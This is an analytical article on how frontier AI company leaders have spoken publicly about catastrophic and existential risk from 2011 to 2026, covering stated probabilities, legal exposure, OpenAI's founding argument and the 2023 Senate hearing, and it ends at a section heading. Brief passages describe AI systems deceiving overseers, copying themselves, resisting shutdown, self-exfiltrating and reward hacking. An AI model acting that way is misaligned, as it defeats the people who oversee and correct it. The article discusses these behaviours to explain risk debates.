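# How frontier AI company leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk

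## The speakers, their audiences and the terms they use

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For more than a decade, people who now run several of these firms have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have said it could cause human extinction. They have competed to build AI over the same years. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, September 2026) describes them as leaders who "fear the race they're trying to win".

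Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, that his group had seen how much the technology would matter and decided "we really needed to do a good job of building it". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, sounds more resigned. In a July 2025 remark quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not he would still "like to be alive to see it happen". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that critics suspect marketing, arguing that talk of danger raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that suits the firms already ahead. Weighing these explanations requires knowing who is speaking, to whom, and about which harm.

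### The companies and their leaders

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which sells subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and charges businesses to use its models. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mostly to companies. In June 2026, analysts at PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models. Google earns most of its money from advertising and also sells access to Gemini. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and records what company leaders say about extreme dangers, DeepMind's leaders regularly raise these dangers in interviews, while Google's do not. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

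Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for an immediate pause in AI development, according to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023). He launched xAI the same year. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI and the social network X became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. The investor Tunguz calculates that the AI segment, which sells advertising on X, subscriptions and computing capacity, brings in 17% of SpaceX's revenue.

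Mark Zuckerberg rarely speaks of extreme risks. His company, Meta, earns most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips on which most of these companies train their models, so he profits whichever of them succeeds. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that Huang called the safety worries "made up".

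Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute lists two xAI co-founders as signers, but not Musk or anyone from Meta.

### What the terms mean

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. *Existential risk* is narrower and covers only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover. A world in which machines permanently held power over people could count as an existential loss even if nobody died.

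California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company that reports on "catastrophic risk" under this law may therefore mean an event more than a hundred million times smaller than extinction.

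Leaders usually describe two routes to disaster, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains both. *Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Loss of control* means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the usual version, in which a system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. A leader can take one route seriously and play down the other. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the concern about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense", but he put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks".

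*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model on data and then test the result, rather than writing its behavior line by line, which is why Amodei says of models that "we grow them more than we build them". Alignment in this sense does little to prevent misuse, because a model that helps a user who wants to kill people is doing what that user intends.

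*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work. Companies define it differently, and ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) rightly calls it "a loosely defined term". *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. The worry that links the two is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and people lose the ability to follow its progress. *Pacing*, a word that spread in 2026, means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories used the word in the title of a public statement (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

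### Where leaders speak and what a false statement costs

An essay gives its author the most control over wording, and it can reach officials, employees and journalists at once. Amodei's January 2026 essay ran to 38 pages, and Anthropic shared it with reporters before publication, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many of the best-known probabilities come from interviews, where someone else picks the questions. Posts on X are quick and partly addressed to rivals. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Musk and then Altman endorsed the idea on X within hours (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

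Careful wording in these settings is not necessarily candid. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This is one person's account, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

For most of the past decade, a misleading forecast in an essay, interview or post carried little legal risk unless it deceived investors. Testimony to Congress, such as the written statement Amodei submitted to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*; Amodei, 2023), carries more. Lying under oath is perjury, and a knowingly false statement to a congressional inquiry can be a federal crime even without an oath. Either can lead to a prison sentence. A sincere prediction that turns out wrong is not a lie, so the threat of prosecution mainly affects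 what witnesses say about their company's conduct and knowledge, and much less what they say about the probability of catastrophe.

A securities filing addresses investors, and lawyers draft it with lawsuits in mind. In the United States, buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a materially false statement or a material omission in the registration document, and the company can be liable even if it did not intend to deceive. It is therefore safest to list every danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, on how common sprawling lists are. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's October 2026 warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gave that warning in a document where understating a risk could cost it far more than overstating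 one.

Company filings can also omit what leaders say in posts. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported an investor group's complaint that SpaceX's filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to make, in any setting, "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies of that size. The prohibition names the developer, not its chief executive, so a court may have to decide when a post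 on a personal account counts as the company's statement.

A leader can avoid the risk of making a false statement in an interview by declining to discuss the subject. The company has less freedom to stay silent, because California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The effect of California's rule will depend on enforcement, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated implementation as a set of open choices.

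### How to read the stated probabilities

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often with no fixed event or time span. Amodei's answers show how much the event can vary. In a July 2023 interview with Fortune (2023), he spoke of a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Later that year, on a technology podcast, he gave a range of 10–25% for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation", as quoted by IBTimes UK. Such an event could leave billions of people alive, but Nolan (2026) describes the same range as the probability that AI "destroys humanity".

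When Amodei was asked on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), he said he hated the term. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which excludes any outcome in between, so they look more like a rough split between hope and fear than an estimate for a defined event.

Musk has kept his estimate steady but changed what it refers to. In Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%. Reilly reported that remark in the *Spectator* and also recorded Musk's 2025 exchange with Senator Ted Cruz about the chance of humanity's annihilation. Musk told Cruz it was 20%, maybe 10%, in five to ten years. By August 2026, he was using the same range for the chance that autonomous systems and robots would annihilate humanity, according to Fong in *Musk highlights existential threat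 amid headlong race for AI*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more exact in a post backing Coxon, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he rates the risk from existing models as low but fears later systems that can improve themselves.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Time span | Conditions |
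|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 (podcast) | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None reported | None reported |
| Musk, 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10%" | Annihilation of humanity | Five to ten years | None reported |
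| Musk, August 2026 | 10–20% | Autonomous systems and robots annihilate humanity | None reported | None reported |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None attached, but his concern is future self-improving systems |

If a speaker gives a time span, the stated risk can be converted to an annual risk, *r*, by assuming it is the same every year. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years means a 90% chance of surviving all ten, so (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.90. That gives *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Musk's answer to Cruz can mean anything from 10% over ten years to 20% over five years, a fourfold range in annual risk, from about 1.05% to about 4.4%. Amodei's figures can't be converted this way because he gives no time period.

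The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. Hubinger thinks the danger comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet, so on his view the annual risk would start well below 1% and rise.

The conditions attached to a prediction matter as much as its date. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). In September 2026 he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". This sounds far grimmer than his 2023 estimate, but it applies only if that condition is met, so the two are not directly comparable.

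Two people who disagree only about when superintelligence will arrive can appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. Suppose both see a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and no danger otherwise. If one thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving this decade and the other 10%, their overall figures for the decade are 10% and 2%. Leaders also seldom say whether their number assumes that companies slow down or that governments step in.

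A speaker who gives a round number has not necessarily calculated it. Axios observed during the September debate that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while almost nobody outside would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. The outsiders have a point, because deep uncertainty about whether a product will kill everyone is alarming whatever figure a speaker attaches to it.

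### Timeline

Most dates before 2026 follow the Future of Life Institute's record.

- **2014:** Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat".
- **2015:** Altman publishes a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence.
- **March 2023:** Musk signs the open letter calling for a pause.
- **May 2023:** Altman asks senators for federal licensing, and three company heads sign the extinction statement.
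- **July 2023:** Amodei warns Congress that AI could help create bioweapons within two to three years.
- **November 2023:** Musk attends the AI Safety Summit in England.
- **September 2024:** Altman foresees vast prosperity in "The Intelligence Age", an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contrasts with Amodei's warnings about jobs.
- **February 2025:** At the Paris AI summit Pichai says the biggest risk could be "missing out"; Amodei calls the summit a missed opportunity.
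- **May 2025:** Altman tells Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership in AI.
- **September 2025:** Amodei gives his 25% figure, and California enacts SB 53.
- **January 2026:** Amodei's long essay warns of civilization-level damage.
- **July 2026:** Altman, Amodei and Hassabis roughly agree on regulation, by the account of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and laboratory employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
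- **8 September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Hubinger backs him.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing; Musk and Altman agree.
- **Late September 2026:** Altman and Amodei urge world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, as Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic's share-sale filing becomes public.

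## The founders' warnings before their companies led the field, 2011–2018

Shane Legg ranked AI as the top risk three years before Musk called it humanity's biggest existential threat. Legg had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010, and the company had no product to sell. According to *Interview series on risks from AI*, Alexander Kruel began questioning researchers about AI risk in 2011 for LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI. Legg told him that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen close behind, but admitted that he knew little about pathogens.

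Kruel asked Legg how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He was more definite about timing, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

Legg said awareness of the risk was too low, but he also saw a danger in greater awareness. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he said, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

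### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to Hurn's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), Google agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The public learned of the board only through a leak.

*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation by Hodson, described a much stronger arrangement. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. These claims come from anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about them.

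If Hodson's sources are right, DeepMind's founders bargained for a legal limit on their buyer as well as giving warnings. But outsiders could not check whether the limit worked. *Deep Mind* (2018), a fuller reprint of the Guardian article, contains the only answer the newspaper ever got on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Andreas Kirsch, who says that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and that the companies then effectively abandoned it. If Kirsch is right, Hassabis's answer was misleading.

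That 2026 commentary also describes a ban on military use as a condition of the sale. Google's 2018 AI principles excluded weapons and surveillance, but the company dropped those exclusions in 2025. In 2026 it signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and DeepMind researcher Alex Turner resigned in protest. Hassabis maintained that DeepMind's principles had not changed. Turner replied that Hassabis had co-written the post removing the weapons exclusion.

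### Musk's demon and Altman's blog posts

Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014, in an unscripted answer to an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). The image is about loss of control, but Musk did not explain how that would happen.

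Musk was more tentative about the remedy, saying he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some oversight, maybe national and international. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported this more strongly, as a call for an international regulatory framework. Musk, Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had already invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain. Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

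Altman explained his reasoning, which Musk had not done. In early 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, which funds young startups, he published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that it was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but ranked it lower because it was unlikely to kill everyone.

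Altman argued that a capable enough machine might wipe people out without malice, in pursuit of some other goal. He compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards the bacteria. Developers give a program something to optimize, and he had learned in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve it in ways nobody predicted. He also argued that most goals could make use of resources that people now use, and that staying in operation helps with many of them.

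Altman gave speed as the reason people would not notice and correct the system in time. He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would improve itself exponentially too, which made progress "a double exponential function". That does not follow from two exponential trends alone. Multiplying e^(at) by e^(bt) gives e^((a+b)t), an ordinary exponential with a higher growth rate. In a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so Altman was assuming that each improvement would make later ones come faster. Legg had been more careful in 2011, when he said that self-improvement could be very fast, or impossible because extra computing power brought strongly diminishing returns. Altman did allow that the change might be gradual, and found it hard to say whether it was ten or a hundred years away.

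Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the United States and all other governments to regulate development, and thought the US would need a new agency to do it. He wanted the rules to cover both deliberate misuse and accidents, and he made five proposals:

1. Look for groups that are training or using significant machine intelligence, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do.
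2. Beyond a certain point, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, human intervention at each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some of the code.
3. Require that the first superhuman system cause no harm to humanity, detect other such systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund groups that comply, especially those doing safety research.
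5. Work out a long-term plan for living alongside such systems, perhaps by merging with them.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first system. He also doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. But he dismissed the fear that regulation would give the lead to another country, since "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the head start of US companies. Ten years later, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be disastrous, and gave US leadership as his reason. He had reversed his view of how fragile the American lead was, though not strictly his policy, since his 2015 list did not include a license to release a model.

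Altman ended the post by thanking the people who had read drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei). Musk had spoken out months earlier, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) treated Altman's proposal for regulation as late.

That June, on stage at an Airbnb conference, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". People have since quoted the line against him, usually without what came next. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in*, also reported Altman saying that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. The Future of Life Institute was delighted. Writing for the institute, Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman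 Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own grant program and joked about running Altman-for-president ads.

The joke was close to what Altman had written seriously in his second post, where he described a good outcome as possible but "not the default case". The line is damning mainly because he sounded comfortable with both parts of it.

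A commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a reprint on LessWrong, thought the posts were honest because Altman had no financial or reputational stake in AGI when he wrote them. The dates are strong evidence against the idea that company heads invented the danger to sell chatbots, which they did not yet have. But Altman already had some involvement in the field. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that he and others spent 2015 discussing whether to start OpenAI.

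The warnings also required little sacrifice. Altman had no laboratory for a regulator to inspect, and Musk's remark did him no harm at Tesla or SpaceX. A person can sincerely want strict rules for an industry and want them less after joining it, so these early statements are good evidence of what the two men believed but don't reliably show how they would act once caution required sacrifices.

### Accidents as engineering problems

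Amodei's own early contribution had no demons and no extinction in it. In June 2016, while working at Google, he and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda on accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They argued that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Most of their examples involve an office cleaning robot:

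- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn to treat a dropped phone differently from a candy wrapper, although its owner cannot check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
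- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is a small, testable version of the problem Altman described, in which a program meets its goal in a way nobody predicted. The agenda gave researchers who thought talk of extinction absurd a reason to work on the same failures. It also made the subject sound much less alarming. A reader could finish the paper without learning that some people working on these problems feared for humanity's survival, and the paper contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

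### The argument for building first

Someone who believes that a technology may kill everyone has an obvious reason not to build it. Founders got from the warning to the company by an argument that they seldom set out in full:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI sooner or later.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how things turn out.
3. Some developers would take more care than others, and we are among the careful ones.
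4. A group can make AI safer only if it works at the frontier.
5. Therefore we should try to build it first.

Altman's posts contain the first two steps. He found it hard to believe that superhuman AI would not arrive at some point, and he thought that what happened with the first system would be "very important". He also wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which assumes that a government can tell them apart. The claim about working at the frontier appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of capabilities to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

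The claim that someone will build AGI anyway was weaker in 2015 than it is now. Altman recalled that AGI "sounded crazy" at the time and that DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. If there was one serious competitor, "someone" largely meant DeepMind, and regulating or persuading one company is easier than restraining several. Even if AGI was inevitable, its date was not necessarily fixed, and a decade's delay could be worth a great deal if safety researchers used it well.

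Being first matters most if progress is sudden. If it is gradual, several companies may build similar systems within months of each other, and the leader's careful practices would not protect anyone from the other companies' systems. Altman's proposed rules further weaken the case for having a careful company finish first. Under them, the first superhuman system could detect rival projects but not act against them, so the careful company would gain only a warning that a less careful one was about to finish.

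DeepMind's founders had negotiated an ethics board, which suggests that they saw themselves as the responsible developers. Musk, Altman and others nevertheless started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with a billion dollars in initial funding according to *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015). Their private emails show that distrust of DeepMind was a strong motive.

The case for working at the frontier is better. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and some failures do appear only in capable systems. But while researchers need access to such models to study these failures, they do not need to own the leading company to get it. "Concrete Problems" set an agenda for the field without a frontier model.

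Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that entering the contest not make it more dangerous. Suppose a careless developer working alone would cause a catastrophe with probability *c*. If a careful group enters, it finishes first with probability *q*, and the risk of catastrophe is then *s*. Otherwise the careless developer finishes first, and the risk is *c′*, which is higher than *c* because the developer has had to hurry. Entry reduces the total risk only if *qs* + (1 − *q*)*c′* < *c*. With invented values of 20% for *c*, 10% for *s* and 30% for *q*, entry reduces the risk only if *c′* is below about 24.3%. A fairly small increase in risk from haste therefore cancels the benefit, and the entrant may have to hurry too, which raises *s*.

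Critics make the same objection without the algebra, arguing that OpenAI's founding started or sped up the race its founders feared. Later events support them. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later launched xAI, and Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Each new company could make the same argument about the existing ones, and each gave the others another rival. The result was the panicked arms race Legg had described, though it took place in public.

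Defenders can answer that Google and others would have pushed ahead anyway. Another commenter on the LessWrong reprint suggested that rapid progress may have been the plan, to provoke regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. No one can test what would have happened without OpenAI. But people who add a competitor to a race they call deadly bear the burden of proof, and the founders' published statements from these years do not meet it.

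### The Charter's promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter tried to answer the objection. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race that left developers too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

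This was an unusual promise for an AI developer, and it addresses the central problem, because two careful groups that merge their efforts no longer have to hurry. Its weaknesses are in the conditions. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious and estimate its chance of success, probably without seeing its unpublished work. The trigger also depends on what counts as AGI, which the Charter defines in terms of economically valuable work. A reckless rival would never qualify, so the promise does not apply where racing is most dangerous. It also does not restrain anyone in the years before the late stage, when companies raise the money and build the computing capacity that make stopping hard. The Charter committed OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge throughout those years.

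In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company later restructured as a for-profit business and removed "safely" from its mission statement. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included the promise to step aside. That month, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring, whereas the 2018 clause would have had OpenAI help another project reach AGI first.

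## The Senate hearing and the extinction statement of May 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. By the end of July, Altman and Amodei had testified to the US Senate about the dangers of AI, and they and Hassabis had signed a public statement containing the word "extinction".

### Musk's signature and Musk's company

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might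 be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point was "now".

Kahn (2023) named Musk and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, among the first 1,100 or so signatories. Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading laboratories signed.

Musk had registered a competitor, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date of the letter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The filing named him as sole director (Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*) and became public only after he had signed the letter.

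The proposed pause would have suited a newcomer because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. A company with no model could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training up to that level while OpenAI paused. This does not prove that Musk signed for advantage. He had been warning about AI since 2014, and registering a company commits its founder to very little. But signing required no sacrifice from him, and the pause would have held back his rivals, so his signature is poor evidence of what he would do if a pause applied to him.

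### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

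Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested a milder reading, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and called that effect his own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, but thought the jobs of the future would be far better. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. His 2015 post was clearly not about employment, but he did not correct the senator's suggestion that it was.

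Marcus told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that this was why he and others had started OpenAI. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

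That is a substantial admission for a chief executive under oath, but it is much weaker than the sentence Blumenthal had read out, because "significant harm" could mean a manipulated election as easily as the end of humanity. Altman never used the word "extinction" in nearly three hours of testimony.

Altman came closest to describing loss of control in an exchange with Senator John Kennedy, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman proposed testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying itself and escaping from its developer's computers. Few viewers would have recognized loss of control in those terms. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the committee that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had assessed GPT-4's ability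 to act autonomously in certain ways before its release. In the same document, he compared how such models work to autocomplete on a phone.

A kinder explanation for Altman's reticence is that the senators mostly wanted to discuss elections, copyright, privacy and children, and he answered what they asked. Near the end he said that the focus on current risks had been appropriate, but that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and also needed discussion. Blumenthal, who had talked with him privately, agreed that the danger from such systems might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus, who had spent the morning criticizing the industry, volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting beside him.

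### The license Altman proposed

Altman gave Kennedy a plan in three parts:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the license away.
2. The agency would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met them.

He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He thought the United States could press other countries to take part because few suppliers make the necessary chips.

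Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what threshold a licensing law should use. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, although regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, and suggested requiring a license for models that can change a person's behavior or beliefs, or that can help create novel biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

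The first trigger, persuasion, conflicts with what Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono earlier, that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI and not for "what these models are capable of today". Marcus had already cited research suggesting that existing language models could shift their users' opinions, so under this trigger GPT-4 may already have needed a license. Altman deserves some latitude because he was improvising after asking to reply later in writing, but the choice of trigger determines whether the scheme would have covered the product OpenAI was selling.

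Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Of the other witnesses, Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, while Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies that oversee them, and he would rather let injured people sue. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientists.

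Hawley also asked about the pause letter. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he thought the letter had the wrong frame. He said the standards a model must meet were what mattered, "not a calendar-clock pause", and that he did not know what companies would do after the six months.

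Altman's objection to a pause of fixed length was reasonable, though the institute had proposed using the time to write the kind of standards he wanted. A six-month pause would not, by his own account, have delayed OpenAI's next main model. It would have made the company's private plan verifiable and applied it to Google and everyone else, which should appeal to someone worried about a race. Marcus, who had signed the letter, told the senators he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was pausing.

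### OpenAI's post on superintelligence

Six days later Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were more direct. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. They argued that, given "the possibility of existential risk", the world could not simply react to problems as they arose.

They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps through a project run by major governments or through an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. They thought superintelligence would eventually need an authority like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

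The three men excluded weaker models from these proposals, saying that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. So OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future systems and ordinary rules on its existing products. This position is coherent if the danger rises steeply with capability, but it also meant that the strictest rules would come later.

They justified building superintelligence by its benefits and by the difficulty of stopping. Stopping, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Yet they hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make their proposed authority workable. An inspector who can tell whether a company has exceeded an annual growth limit can also tell whether it has exceeded a limit of zero. If monitoring is good enough to enforce a growth limit, surveillance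 can't be the main objection to a ban. A better objection, which the post does not make, is that a ban gives developers more reason to cheat, because a growth limit still lets them make progress and earn money.

### The extinction statement, word by word
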